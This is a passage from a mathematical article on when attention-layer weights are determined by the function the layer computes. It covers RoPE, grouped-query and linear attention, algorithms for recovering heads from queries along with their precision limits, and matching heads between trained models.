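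For example, suppose the two-head toy layer adds $(1,0)$ to its first token and $(0,1)$ to its second. Given two zero vectors, it returns $(2,3)$ and $(1,2)$, the same outputs it gave for $(1,0),(0,1)$ without these additions. If $p_i$ is the vector added at position $i$, an observer can make every token equal $q$ after the addition by submitting $q-p_1$, $q-p_2$ and so on. An observer limited to a fixed vocabulary can't do this, because two copies of a word become different vectors after the addition.

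Other schemes add to each score a number that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The language model T5 learns these numbers. ALiBi fixes them in advance, lowering each score by the distance times a slope that differs from head to head. The added number doesn't depend on the queries or keys, so basis changes still cancel. But ALiBi assigns its slopes to the head slots, so swapping the weights of two heads doesn't swap their slopes, and reordering the heads is no longer a symmetry.

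### A QK matrix for every distance

Rotary position encoding (RoPE) groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. A head of size 64 has 32 pairs. The fastest turns by one radian per position and the slowest by about 0.00013. When the token at position $m$ attends to the one at position $n$, only the difference between the two rotations matters, and the score is

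$$\frac{x_mW^Q\,R_{m-n}\,W^{K\top}x_n^\top}{\sqrt{D_k}},$$

where $R_n$ is the matrix that turns every pair by its angle for $n$ positions. So a head has a whole family of QK matrices $A_i^n=W_i^QR_nW_i^{K\top}/\sqrt{D_k}$, one for each relative distance $n$. Distance zero is a special case. It occurs only when a token attends to itself, and $xAx^\top$ depends only on the symmetric part of $A$, so $A_i^0$ stands for the symmetric part.

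The 2026 version of the independence theorem by Tran and colleagues covers any layer whose QK matrices depend on relative distance. It assumes that any two heads have different matrices for at least one distance, and that no head's matrix is zero for any distance. The conclusion is the same as before.

Their proof compares exponents, as in the two-head table for the layer without positions, but distinguishes the heads differently. Suppose two heads have the same matrix at distance 1 and different ones at distance 2. One term assigns the token at distance 1 to the first head and the token at distance 2 to the second. Swapping the heads gives a different exponent, because their matrices at distance 2 differ, so the original term has to vanish by itself and both OV matrices are zero.

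For a bare layer there is a shorter route, which works because a zero vector stays zero however far we rotate it. Let the last token be $q$, put tokens $u_1,\dots,u_N$ at distances $1$ to $N$ before it, and put $m$ zero vectors further back. Every zero vector has score 0 for every head, so head $i$ contributes

$$\frac{v_iB_i}{m+\rho_i},\qquad \rho_i=e^{qA_i^0q^\top}+\sum_{n=1}^{N}e^{qA_i^nu_n^\top},$$

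where $v_i$ is the same sum with each exponential multiplied by its token. If $N$ is large enough for every pair of families to differ somewhere between distance 0 and distance $N$, almost every choice of tokens makes the $\rho_i$ all different. The polynomial argument in $m$ then gives $v_iB_i=0$. This holds for almost all tokens and so, by continuity, for all of them. Setting every $u_n$ to zero leaves $qB_i=0$ for all $q$, hence $B_i=0$.

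This argument uses only the last token's output, so it also holds with causal masks, and it works even when matrices are zero. However, it requires zero vectors as inputs, which LayerNorm and RMSNorm don't normally produce.

### What remains of the query and key symmetries

The second theorem of Tran and colleagues compares two RoPE layers with heads of the same size. It assumes that every weight matrix has full rank and that, within each layer, the families are pairwise distinct and contain no zero matrix. (Full rank already makes every $A_i^n$ with $n\neq0$ nonzero, so the last assumption only adds something at distance zero.) If the layers compute the same function, they have the same number of heads, and their weights differ by an element of

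$$\left((\mathbb{C}^\times)^{D_k/2}\times GL(D_v)\right)^h\rtimes S_h,$$

where $\mathbb{C}^\times$ is the group of nonzero complex numbers. Values and outputs keep all their freedom, since no rotation comes between them. The queries and keys of each head keep one complex number per coordinate pair, where the standard layer allows any invertible $D_k\times D_k$ matrix.

To see why, write $Q_j$ and $K_j$ for the two columns of the query and key matrices that belong to pair $j$, which turns by $\varphi_j$ per position, and let $J$ be the quarter turn. Up to the factor $\sqrt{D_k}$,

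$$A^n=\sum_j\left(\cos(n\varphi_j)\,Q_jK_j^\top+\sin(n\varphi_j)\,Q_jJK_j^\top\right).$$

The speeds are all different, so these sines and cosines are linearly independent as functions of $n$, and the family determines $Q_jK_j^\top$ and $Q_jJK_j^\top$ separately for every pair. The first product allows a change of basis by an invertible $2\times2$ matrix $M_j$. The second product survives this change only if $M_jJM_j^{-1}=J$, that is, if $M_j$ commutes with the quarter turn. The real $2\times2$ matrices that do are

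$$\begin{bmatrix}a&-b\\b&a\end{bmatrix},$$

which act on the plane as multiplication by $a+bi$. They rotate and scale, but can't stretch one direction more than another.

As an example, take one pair, the query $(1,1)$ and the key $(1,1)$, and suppose for simplicity that one position is a quarter turn.

| Change of basis | Query | Key | Score at distance 0 | Score at distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
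| None | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Complex number $1+i$ | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Stretch by 2 and ½ | (2, ½) | (½, 2) | 2 | −3.75 |

Without positions, the stretched head is a duplicate of the original, but with RoPE the two heads have different families, so neither can reproduce the other. RoPE therefore makes duplicates rarer as well as shrinking the group.

RoPE also makes the coordinates inside a head more meaningful. In the standard layer, nothing about an individual query coordinate is identifiable, but in a RoPE layer the function determines how much each pair of coordinates contributes to each score. "This head relies mostly on its slowest-rotating pairs" is therefore a claim about the function. The function still doesn't determine the direction of a query within a pair.

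For 12 heads of size 64, the count of directions without effect becomes

$$12\times(64+64^2)=49{,}920,$$

compared with 98,304 for the standard layer. Queries and keys account for only 768 of these. Wang and Wang and Morrow arrive at the same freedom for queries and keys by looking for the matrices that commute with every rotation.

The count assumes that the rotation speeds are different and nonzero. If two coordinate pairs rotated at the same speed, any invertible complex $2\times2$ matrix could mix them, giving eight directions of freedom instead of the four from two separate complex numbers. Some models leave part of each head unrotated, and those coordinates keep the full freedom of a standard head.

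On short texts, the slow pairs come close to both exceptions. In a text of 100 tokens, eight of the 32 pairs turn by less than a tenth of a radian between the first token and the last. A moderate change of basis that mixes these eight pairs barely alters the scores, although it is not a symmetry.

### Whether the smaller group makes RoPE more expressive

Tran and colleagues infer from the smaller group that a RoPE layer represents a strictly larger class of functions than a standard layer or one with sinusoidal encodings. They offer this as a reason for RoPE's popularity. The inference doesn't hold if "larger" means that RoPE layers can represent every function the others can.

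A RoPE head can copy a standard head only if its QK matrix is the same at every distance. Because RoPE keeps rotating every coordinate pair as distance grows, the QK matrices average to zero over long distances, so they can all be equal only if they are all zero. By the independence theorem, a combination of RoPE heads can't copy the head either. The only functions that both standard and RoPE layers can compute are those whose canonical heads take plain averages. Layers with sinusoidal encodings can also compute functions that RoPE layers can't. For example, given a single zero vector, a layer that adds position vectors returns $p_1(B_1+\dots+B_h)$, while a RoPE layer returns zero.

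With the same number of weights, RoPE layers form a family of higher dimension than layers without RoPE, because there are fewer directions in which the weights can change without changing what the layer computes. At the size of GPT-2 small, the dimension rises from 2,260,992 to 2,309,376, or about 2%. Going from 12 heads to 24 at the same width, without RoPE, gives almost exactly the same increase.

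I doubt the 2% explains why nearly everyone uses RoPE, and counting symmetries would favour some useless designs. Suppose we replaced the rotations with an unrelated random rotation of all 64 coordinates for each distance. Generically, only multiples of the identity commute with all of these, so each head would have a one-dimensional family of query-key symmetries instead of a 64-dimensional one. If fewer symmetries made a design better, this scheme would beat RoPE, but a model would have to learn each distance separately because the rotations for nearby distances would be unrelated. Compared with a bare layer, RoPE clearly adds information about relative order.

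### Query heads that share keys and values

In grouped-query attention (GQA), the query heads are divided into groups, and all heads in a group use the same key matrix and the same value matrix. This saves memory when a model generates text, because it has to store fewer keys and values. Each query head keeps its own query matrix and output block, so head $i$ in group $g$ has

$$A_i=\frac{W_i^QW_g^{K\top}}{\sqrt{D_k}},\qquad B_i=W_g^VW_i^O .$$

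When heads share keys and values, the layer is still a sum of heads, so the original theorem applies without change and the layer's function determines its canonical heads. Duplicates are easier to handle than in the standard layer, because two heads in one group with the same query matrix merge into a head with OV matrix $W_g^V(W_1^O+W_2^O)$, which still fits into a single head of the original size.

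The weights have less freedom than before. Suppose two GQA layers of the same shape compute the same function, all their matrices have full rank, and no layer has two heads with the same QK matrix. The heads then match one to one. Within a group, the rows of every QK matrix span the column space of the shared key matrix, and the columns of every OV matrix span the column space of the shared value matrix. If no two groups of the first layer agree in both spaces, heads from different groups can't match heads in the same group of the second layer, so the matching keeps each group together. This condition holds for generic weights when the head dimension is smaller than the model's width.

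Inside a group, the new key matrix has the form $W_g^K(M_g^{-1})^\top$ for some invertible $M_g$. Because the key matrix has linearly independent columns, every query matrix in the group must change by the same $M_g$. Similarly, one matrix $N_g$ changes the value matrix and all the group's output blocks. The symmetry group therefore has one copy of $GL(D_k)\times GL(D_v)$ per group of heads. The only reorderings still allowed are those of query heads within a group and those of whole groups.

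Consider four query heads of size 1 with nonzero OV matrices, in two groups whose key vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. In each group, one head has the query vector $(1,0)$ and the other has $(0,1)$. The QK matrices are

$$\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\ \begin{bmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{group 1}},\qquad \underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\ \begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{group 2}} .$$

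Doubling the key vector of group 1 preserves the function only if we halve both of the group's query vectors. Swapping the two heads within a group also preserves the function, as does swapping the two groups. But if we swapped heads 2 and 3, group 1 would need its shared key vector to lie along $(1,0)$ for one head and along $(0,1)$ for the other. Of the 24 possible orders, $2!\times2!\times2!=8$ preserve the function.

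Meta's Llama 2 70B (2023) has 64 query heads of size 128 in eight groups and also uses RoPE. Under both designs together, each group still has one free complex number per pair of query and key coordinates. The table gives the directions that have no effect in one attention layer with the same number and size of heads.

| Design | Queries and keys | Values and outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,152 |
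| RoPE only | 8,192 | 1,048,576 | 1,056,768 |
| Eight groups only | 131,072 | 131,072 | 262,144 |
| RoPE and eight groups | 1,024 | 131,072 | 132,096 |

Morrow also derives the shared query-key transformation and gives the correct formula for a layer with both RoPE and GQA, which is the number of groups times the head size. For Llama 2 70B, this formula gives 1,024, but Morrow quotes 131,072, which leaves out the effect of RoPE. Morrow's analysis of GQA covers only queries and keys, with the heads in a fixed order, so it omits the values, which account for 99% of the remaining redundancy. Even with the values included, the total redundancy is less than 0.1% of the layer's roughly 151 million attention weights.

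GQA also shows that a smaller symmetry group does not imply greater expressivity. Its symmetry group is smaller than that of standard attention, but it also computes a smaller class of functions, because every GQA layer is a standard layer in which some heads have equal key and value matrices.

### Attention without softmax

With softmax, the work in an attention layer grows with the square of the text's length, because every token needs a score for every other. Linear attention uses the scores themselves as weights:

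$$F(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}XA_iX^\top XB_i .$$

If a model computes the $D\times D$ matrix $X^\top X$ first, the work grows only linearly with the length. The weights may be negative and needn't sum to one.

The independence theorem fails for such layers. Each head's output is linear in its QK matrix, so the three heads

$$(A_1,B),\quad(A_2,B),\quad(A_1+A_2,-B)$$

cancel on every input, whatever $A_1$ and $A_2$ are. For a numerical case, let the tokens be single numbers, take the sequence $2,1$ and look at the output for the last token.

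| QK number | OV number | Adds without softmax | Adds with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln2$ | 1 | 3.466 | 1.667 |
| $2\ln2$ | 1 | 6.931 | 1.800 |
| $3\ln2$ | −1 | −10.397 | −1.889 |
| Layer output | | 0 | 1.578 |

A linear layer's function depends on its heads only through the map $C\mapsto\sum_iA_iCB_i$ on symmetric matrices, evaluated at $C=X^\top X$. When tokens have a single coordinate, this map is determined by one number, the sum of the products $A_iB_i$, so one head can replace any number of heads, unlike with softmax. For tokens with $D$ coordinates, $D^2$ heads are always enough if their ranks are unrestricted.

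A single linear head is nearly unique. Henry and colleagues proved that its function, if not zero, fixes $A$ and $B$ up to a factor that moves between them, as in $(2A,\tfrac12B)$, unless both matrices have rank one. In the rank-one case, write $A=q^\top k$ and $B=v^\top o$ with row vectors $q,k,v,o$. Then

$$ACB=q^\top(kCv^\top)\,o,$$

and since $C$ is symmetric, $kCv^\top=vCk^\top$. So the key vector and the value vector can trade places. With softmax a single head has neither ambiguity: doubling $A$ sharpens the attention weights, and no change to $B$ can undo that.

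For several linear heads, size matters. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ each have rank 64, their sum usually has rank 128, too much for a third head of size 64. The three-head cancellation is therefore not available to most layers with small heads. In fact, generic linear heads are still unique up to order, basis changes and rescaling if there are at least three of them, each of size two or more, and their sizes add up to $D$. To see this, put the query matrices side by side in a matrix $Q$ and stack the output blocks in a matrix $O$. Both are generically invertible, and, up to a constant factor,

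$$\sum_iA_iCB_i=Q\begin{bmatrix}W_1^{K\top}CW_1^V&&\\&\ddots&\\&&W_h^{K\top}CW_h^V\end{bmatrix}O .$$

As $C$ varies, the blocks generically take all values independently. Multiplying on the left and right by invertible matrices can map the set of all block-diagonal matrices onto itself only by reordering the blocks and changing bases inside them. So the function determines the blocks, and the argument for a single head applies to each block.

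Sharing keys and values destroys this uniqueness. If two linear heads in a group have query matrices $Q_1,Q_2$ and output blocks $O_1,O_2$, we can replace these by

$$Q_1+Q_2,\quad Q_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad O_1,\quad O_2-O_1 .$$

Multiplying out shows that the layer still computes the same function, and no matrix has changed size. In general, any invertible matrix can mix the heads of a group, so the division into "head 1" and "head 2" is as arbitrary as a choice of basis. With softmax, the same layer has unique heads.

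Henry and colleagues left layers with several heads to future work and mentioned only reorderings as a new source of symmetry, but the shared-key example shows that there can be others. In a May 2026 conference talk, *On the Identifiability of Transformer Self-Attention*, Henry studied multi-head layers using algebraic geometry for linear attention and complex analysis for softmax attention. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) notes that the known result for stacks of linear-attention layers covers only one head per layer.

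### Which part of softmax separates the heads

Henry attributes the loss of symmetry to softmax's normalisation, the division by the sum. Softmax also takes exponentials, and either step alone can separate heads.

Suppose a layer uses $e^{s}$ as the weight for a score $s$ and never divides. Adding a token $y$ to the input changes the output at $x$ by

$$\sum_ie^{xA_iy^\top}\,yB_i .$$

For distinct QK matrices these exponentials are linearly independent, so if the change is always zero, every OV matrix is zero.

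Now keep the division and replace the exponential by another positive function $\varphi$. In the sequence with one altered token $x$ and $m$ copies of $q$, the weight on the altered token is again $r_i/(m+r_i)$, this time with

$$r_i=\frac{\varphi(qA_ix^\top)}{\varphi(qA_iq^\top)} .$$

The poles are still at $m=-r_i$, and the repeated-token proof still works as long as different heads have different $r_i$ for some tokens. For a non-constant analytic $\varphi$, two different QK matrices give the same $r$ for all tokens only if $\varphi$ is even and the matrices are negatives of each other. For example, $\varphi(s)=e^{s^2}$ gives $A$ and $-A$ the same attention weights, so the heads $(A,B)$ and $(-A,-B)$ cancel. Konda found the same sign ambiguity, and no other, for generic stacks of single-head layers with such functions.

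## Recovering the heads from the layer's outputs

A layer's outputs on all inputs determine its canonical heads, but the uniqueness proof gives no way to find them. The observer described earlier can submit any sequence of vectors but gets back only one number, computed at the last token. We assume this number is a fixed weighted sum of the output's coordinates. Each OV matrix then reduces to a single column $v_i$, and the observer has to find the pairs $(A_i,v_i)$. Here $H$ is the number of canonical heads and $d$ is the length of the token vectors.

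### A single head takes two tokens

If the layer has only one head, Bhattamishra and colleagues need no sequence longer than two tokens. The output on a single token $x$ is $xv$, so $d$ such queries reveal all of $v$. The observer then submits $q+u$ followed by $q$, and receives

$$qv+\sigma(qAu^\top)\,uv,\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} .$$

Only the attention weight $\sigma(qAu^\top)$ is still unknown. Solving for it and inverting $\sigma$ gives the value of $qAu^\top$, and therefore one linear equation in the entries of $A$. Using $d^2$ well-chosen pairs of $q$ and $u$ gives enough equations to find $A$. The total is $d^2+d$ queries, which equals the number of unknowns.

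With two heads, the inversion fails because the output now contains two different $\sigma$ terms, and we can't recover two numbers from their sum. Bhattamishra and colleagues could still query heads in orthogonal subspaces one at a time, but only if the learner knows a basis for each subspace. They conjectured that a learner could find the subspaces from the layer's second derivatives, but they didn't prove it, partly because queries give those derivatives only approximately.

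### Reading off one pole per head

In August 2026 Kim and Kim removed the assumption about subspaces. Their algorithm uses the repeated-token formula from the independence proof, in which $m$ copies of $q$ follow one altered token $q+u$ and the output on $q$ alone is subtracted:

$$R(m)=\sum_{i=1}^{H}\frac{c_ir_i}{m+r_i},\qquad r_i=e^{s_i},\quad s_i=qA_iu^\top,\quad c_i=uv_i .$$

The independence proof needed only the fact that the poles at $m=-r_i$ are all different. Kim and Kim compute where they are.

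Putting the $H$ fractions over a common denominator gives $P(m)/Q(m)$, where $Q$ has degree $H$ and leading coefficient 1, and $P$ has degree at most $H-1$. Together, the two polynomials have $2H$ unknown coefficients, which the $2H$ values $R(1),\dots,R(2H)$ determine. To see this, suppose that $P_1/Q_1$ and $P_2/Q_2$ both fit these values. Then $P_1Q_2-P_2Q_1$ has degree at most $2H-1$ but vanishes at $2H$ points, so it is zero and the two fractions are the same.

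Take the two-head toy layer again, with $q=(1,0)$ and $u=(1,1)$. Let the observer see half of the output's first coordinate minus a quarter of its second.

| Copies $m$ | Head 2 adds | Head 1 adds | Observer's $R(m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −3/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −3/5 | 1/15 |
| 3 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2/5 | −3/7 | −1/35 |

The observer sees only the last column. At $m=3$ it contains a zero, because the two heads happen to cancel there. Write $P(m)=\alpha m+\beta$ and $Q(m)=m^2+\gamma m+\delta$. The condition $P(m)=R(m)Q(m)$ gives four linear equations:

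$$\begin{aligned}
\alpha+\beta&=\tfrac14(1+\gamma+\delta), & 2\alpha+\beta&=\tfrac1{15}(4+2\gamma+\delta),\\
3\alpha+\beta&=0, & 4\alpha+\beta&=-\tfrac1{35}(16+4\gamma+\delta).
\end{aligned}$$

The solution is $\alpha=-1$, $\beta=3$, $\gamma=4$ and $\delta=3$, so

$$R(m)=\frac{3-m}{(m+1)(m+3)}=\frac{2}{m+1}-\frac{3}{m+3}.$$

The poles are at $-1$ and $-3$, so $r=1$ and $r=3$. The numerators $2$ and $-3$ are the products $c_ir_i$, so $c=2$ and $c=-1$, respectively. Taking logarithms of the $r$ values gives $s=0$ and $s=\ln3$. The observer now has one pair $(s,c)$ for each head, at this choice of $q$ and $u$.

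### Deciding which readings belong to the same head

One reading per head does not determine a whole matrix, so the observer must repeat the procedure for many choices of $q$ and $u$. The pairs come out in no particular order each time. Suppose the observer switches to $q=(2,1)$ and tries two directions for $u$, then their sum.

| Direction $u$ | One reading | The other reading |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | $s=\ln3,\ c=2$ | $s=2\ln3,\ c=-1$ |
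| $(2,1)$ | $s=2\ln3,\ c=2$ | $s=4\ln3,\ c=-2$ |
| $(3,2)$ | $s=3\ln3,\ c=4$ | $s=6\ln3,\ c=-3$ |

Each column of the table belongs to one head, even though the value $2\ln3$ appears for both of the first two directions. For a fixed $q$, a head's $s$ is linear in $u$, so its reading for $(3,2)$ must be the sum of its readings for $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$. The columns satisfy this, since in units of $\ln3$ their entries give $1+2=3$ and $2+4=6$. If both readings of $2\ln3$ came from the same head, the third row would have to contain $4\ln3$, which it does not.

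Once the readings are matched, the observer can find each head's $v$ by solving linear equations. The head in the first column has $uv=2$ for both $u=(1,1)$ and $u=(2,1)$, so $v=(0,2)^\top$. The other has $v=(-1,0)^\top$. If the observer had matched $c=-1$ from the first row with $c=2$ from the second, they would have found $v=(3,-4)^\top$, which belongs to no head in the layer.

Kim and Kim choose $d$ random directions $u_i$ and $d$ random base tokens $q_j$. They use sums of directions to carry the labels from one $u_i$ to the next, and sums of base tokens to carry them from one $q_j$ to the next. This gives each head a labelled value of $s$ for each of the $d^2$ pairs $(u_i, q_j)$, which is enough to solve for its QK matrix. A false match could occur only if unrelated values happened to add up exactly, which has probability zero for random vectors.

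### The guarantee

The procedure reads the poles for $d^2$ combinations of $u_i$ and $q_j$, for $d-1$ sums of directions and for $d(d-1)$ combinations that involve a sum of base tokens, or $2d^2-1$ times in all. Each time takes $2H$ queries. One further query supplies a one-token output. The observer can calculate all the other one-token outputs after finding the vectors $v_i$, since the output on $q$ alone is $q(v_1+\dots+v_H)$. The total is

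$$2H(2d^2-1)+1=4Hd^2-2H+1$$

queries of at most $2H+1$ tokens. Kim and Kim prove that this recovers every pair $(A_i,v_i)$ up to order, with probability one over the random choice of vectors.

For two heads and tokens of length 2, the formula gives 29 queries for 12 unknown numbers. For a bare layer of GPT-2 small's size, it gives about 28.3 million queries of up to 25 tokens, or four per unknown number. An observer who knows that the QK matrices have rank at most $r$ can recover the heads with a number of queries proportional to $Hrd$. An observer who knows only an upper bound $H_0$ on $H$ can take $2H_0$ values of $R$ each time and find the lowest-degree fraction that fits them, whose degree is the number of canonical heads.

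The layer's outputs on three-token inputs are enough to determine the heads, but nobody has turned the proof of this into a procedure for recovering them. The algorithm uses longer sequences because it needs $R$ at $2H$ different values of $m$.

The heads can be recovered even when a feed-forward network follows the attention layer, if that network uses ReLU and has no biases. Bhattamishra and colleagues noticed that reversing the sign of every token leaves all the scores unchanged, because each score is a product of two tokens. The attention output therefore changes sign. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-a)=a$, subtracting the output on $-X$ from the output on $X$ removes the ReLU and leaves a sum of heads again. Kim and Kim apply their algorithm to these differences, which doubles the number of queries.

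All of this assumes exact real numbers. The layer must return its output with infinitely many correct digits, and the observer must solve equations, factor polynomials and take logarithms without error.

### Learning from inputs one did not choose

The algorithm also depends on being able to choose the inputs. Chen and Li (2024), in *Provably learning a multi-head attention layer*, study a learner that cannot choose them. It receives sequences whose coordinates are all $+1$ or $-1$ at random, together with the layer's full output matrix for each sequence. Repeated tokens are almost useless in this setting because they are so rare. Two random tokens of length 20 match about one time in a million, and longer tokens practically never match.

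Chen and Li give an algorithm that runs in time $(kd)^{O(H^3)}$ for $H$ heads and sequences of $k$ tokens. The number of heads is in the exponent, whereas Kim and Kim's query count grows only in proportion to it. Chen and Li also give a different kind of guarantee, that the learned layer's predictions are close to the true ones on average over random inputs, under several conditions that keep the weights from being degenerate. The learner uses estimated heads to make these predictions, but the theorem doesn't bound the error of those estimates.

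Some of this computation may be unavoidable. Chen and Li prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from statistical averages over the examples needs either $d^{H}$ queries, up to a constant factor in the exponent, or correspondingly precise averages. This holds even for sequences of two tokens. Under a cryptographic assumption, they also rule out every polynomial-time method when the number of heads grows with the dimension. But the hard layers in these proofs don't meet the conditions that Chen and Li's algorithm requires, so a faster method might still exist for typical layers.

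Being able to choose the inputs therefore changes the problem a great deal. The layer's outputs on a finite set of observed texts may determine the heads in principle without giving a feasible way to compute them.

### What rounding does

Kim and Kim tested their algorithm on layers with random weights, 100 for each combination of $d$ and $H$. They first rounded the layer's outputs to 180 significant digits and used 180-digit arithmetic for everything else. The algorithm recovered every head in all 800 layers, and the error in the weights was always below $10^{-100}$. For each of the largest layers, which had eight heads and tokens of length 128, it recovered 132,096 unknown numbers from 524,273 queries.

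They then rounded the outputs to double precision, the usual format for scientific computing, which keeps about 16 digits. They still used 180 digits for the rest of the calculation. A run counted as a success if it returned all the heads with a total error below 0.01.

| $d$ | $H$ | 180 digits | Double precision | Double precision, all one-token outputs queried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 100 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
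| 3 | 4 | 100 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 31 of 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 8 | 4 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The last column shows that part of the failure comes from saving queries. The original algorithm calculates most one-token outputs from its estimates of $v_i$, so an error in those estimates spreads to everything that follows. Querying these outputs directly takes only $2d-2$ more queries and raises the success rate for four heads from 1 to 31, but it makes no difference for eight heads.

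The 180-digit results suggest that double precision, which carries only 16 digits, would fail here. With $d=3$ and $H=8$, the smallest error in any of the 100 layers was about $4\times10^{-142}$, so the calculation lost 38 digits even in the easiest case.

In another experiment, Kim and Kim added small errors of known size to the outputs and measured how much larger the resulting errors in the weights were. The median magnification was about seven million for two heads and $d=3$, about $5\times10^{11}$ for three heads, and about $10^{15}$ for four heads and $d=4$. At a magnification of $10^{15}$, an output error of $10^{-16}$ would become an error of roughly 0.1 in the weights, ten times the threshold for success.

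The magnification is so large because the curves $1/(m+r)$ for different $r$ look much alike. Compare two terms with $r=1$ and $r=1.2$ to a doubled term with $r=1.1$:

| $m$ | $\frac{1}{m+1}+\frac{1}{m+1.2}$ | $\frac{2}{m+1.1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9545 | 0.9524 |
| 2 | 0.6458 | 0.6452 |
| 3 | 0.4881 | 0.4878 |
| 4 | 0.3923 | 0.3922 |

An observer who sees only two decimal places can't tell whether there are two heads here or one. With more heads, there are more ways for the curves to nearly match each other. Kim and Kim's worst-case bound for one step of the calculation contains the smallest gap between two values of $r$, raised to the power $H(H-1)/2$. For eight heads the power is 28, so a gap of 0.1 contributes a factor of $10^{-28}$. Typical layers do better than this, but 16 digits of precision are still not enough.

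Recovering a single head requires much less precise outputs, although inverting $\sigma$ can still magnify errors. Attention weights of 0.9999 and 0.99999 correspond to score differences of 9.2 and 11.5, so a tiny error in a weight near 1 can produce a large error in the score. Bhattamishra and colleagues avoid this by submitting shorter vectors, which keep the attention weight between about 0.38 and 0.62. In that range, inverting $\sigma$ magnifies an error at most fivefold. If the head's matrices have bounded size and the nonzero entries of $v$ aren't too small, the tolerable output error for a given accuracy in $A$ shrinks only in proportion to $1/d$. Most of the difficulty with several heads therefore comes from separating them.

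### Why nearly equal heads defeat any uniform bound

Could a better algorithm cope with rounding? For many layers it could, but Kim and Kim show that no algorithm can guarantee it for all layers whose heads are distinct. Their example has tokens with a single coordinate and two heads with opposite values:

$$(A_1,v_1)=(a,\mu),\qquad (A_2,v_2)=(a+\varepsilon,-\mu).$$

These are two canonical heads for any $\varepsilon>0$, but when $\varepsilon$ is small, they have nearly the same attention weights and their contributions nearly cancel. We can bound what is left using the derivative of a head's weighted average with respect to its QK number, which is the last token times the variance of the tokens under the attention weights. If every token is at most $B$ in absolute value, the variance is at most $B^2$, so in absolute value the derivative is at most $B^3$ and the layer's output is at most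 $\mu\varepsilon B^3$.

Let tokens go up to 10, and let $\mu=1$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-9}$. The output never exceeds $10^{-6}$, whatever $a$ is. If readings can be off by $10^{-6}$, an observer could read zero on every query, whether the layer's QK numbers are $0$ and $10^{-9}$ or $1$ and $1+10^{-9}$. The two layers' heads differ by 1, so any estimate is off by at least ½ for one of them. Allowing larger tokens doesn't help, because once a deterministic learner has fixed its finite list of queries, we can choose $\varepsilon$ small enough that those queries can't distinguish the layers. If a learner chooses queries at random, its probability of success is at most ½ on at least one of the two layers.

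Even the number of heads is unstable here. For arbitrarily small positive $\varepsilon$ the layer has two canonical heads, but at $\varepsilon=0$ they merge and vanish, leaving none.

Kim and Kim prove a bound for each layer. If the output errors are small enough, the errors in the weights are at most a constant times the output errors. The constant depends on the layer and the query vectors, and no single constant works for all layers. It is larger when two values of $r$ are close together or some $c_i$ is close to zero.

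The observer in this example can approximate the layer's function closely but fails to find its heads. The guess that the layer always returns zero is within one millionth of the true output on every permitted input. So a close match in behaviour doesn't mean the observer has found the right heads, or even the right number of them.

If the outputs are coarse enough, the heads can be impossible to recover, however different they are. Suppose the observer learns only whether the output is positive. If tokens are single numbers and the two heads have values $1$ and $-1$, then for any given input the answer depends only on which head has the larger QK number, so no number of queries can distinguish the QK numbers 0 and 1 from 0 and 2.

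### Extraction at ordinary precision

Kim and Kim's failures in double precision were those of one algorithm that received one number per query. On December 3, 2026, Zheng, Chen and Dong reported in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* that they had recovered a much larger target from outputs in ordinary number formats. Their attack applies to a complete transformer block with attention, a feed-forward network, two RMSNorm steps and two residual connections, but no positional encodings. The observer sees the whole output vector at the last token.

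The attack starts by making all the heads behave alike, instead of looking for poles, a method Zheng and colleagues call numerically fragile. If the last token is the zero vector, every score is zero and every head takes a plain average, so the attention output depends only on the sum of the OV matrices, which the observer estimates first. On one-token inputs the attention output also depends only on this sum, so the observer can subtract the attention layer's effect and fit the feed-forward network to the remaining output. The observer then reconstructs the individual heads, and finally adjusts all the parts together until they reproduce the block's outputs.

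Zheng and colleagues tested blocks with up to eight heads, tokens of length 256 and just over a million weights. At the largest size they needed between a quarter and half a query per weight, with each query returning 256 numbers. On new inputs, the relative error of the recovered block's output was at most $2.2\times10^{-15}$ in double precision. It was about 0.1% in FP16 and 0.8% in BF16.

Double precision therefore does not always prevent extraction. This result is compatible with the example of nearly equal heads, because that example concerns the worst case and these blocks were synthetic. The error figures also measure how closely the outputs agree, and close agreement still leaves the heads uncertain when two of them are nearly the same.

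These attacks are still far from working on a deployed model. They submit arbitrary vectors to a single layer or block whose architecture the attacker knows. Zheng and colleagues mention one November 2026 attack on several layers at once, with rotary encodings, but it was carried out on small synthetic models, with access to the final vectors at every position and 128-bit arithmetic. Someone querying a commercial language model can submit only words from its vocabulary, and sees the result after dozens of layers. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite a 2024 attack on models of that kind by Nicholas Carlini and others, which recovered the width and an embedding matrix but no attention heads.

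## Matching heads between two trained models

Head 5 of one trained model has no particular relation to head 5 of another. If we train the same architecture twice from different random weights, both runs may produce a head that attends to the previous token, but it could be head 5 in one model and head 11 in the other, and its queries and keys would use different coordinates. To compare or combine the two models, we first have to decide which heads correspond and put them in a common basis.

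To match the heads of two trained models, we can use the layer's symmetry group to reorder one model's heads and change bases inside them without changing what the model computes. But the uniqueness theorem doesn't guarantee that this will line the heads up, because it applies to layers with the same function, and two training runs practically never produce exactly the same function. How well the heads match is therefore an empirical question.

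### Why averaging unmatched weights fails

A common test is to average the two models' weights and see whether the result still works. If $\mathcal L(\theta)$ is the loss of a model with weights $\theta$, the loss barrier between $\theta$ and $\theta'$ is

$$\max_{0\le t\le 1}\Big[\mathcal L\big((1-t)\theta+t\theta'\big)-(1-t)\mathcal L(\theta)-t\mathcal L(\theta')\Big].$$

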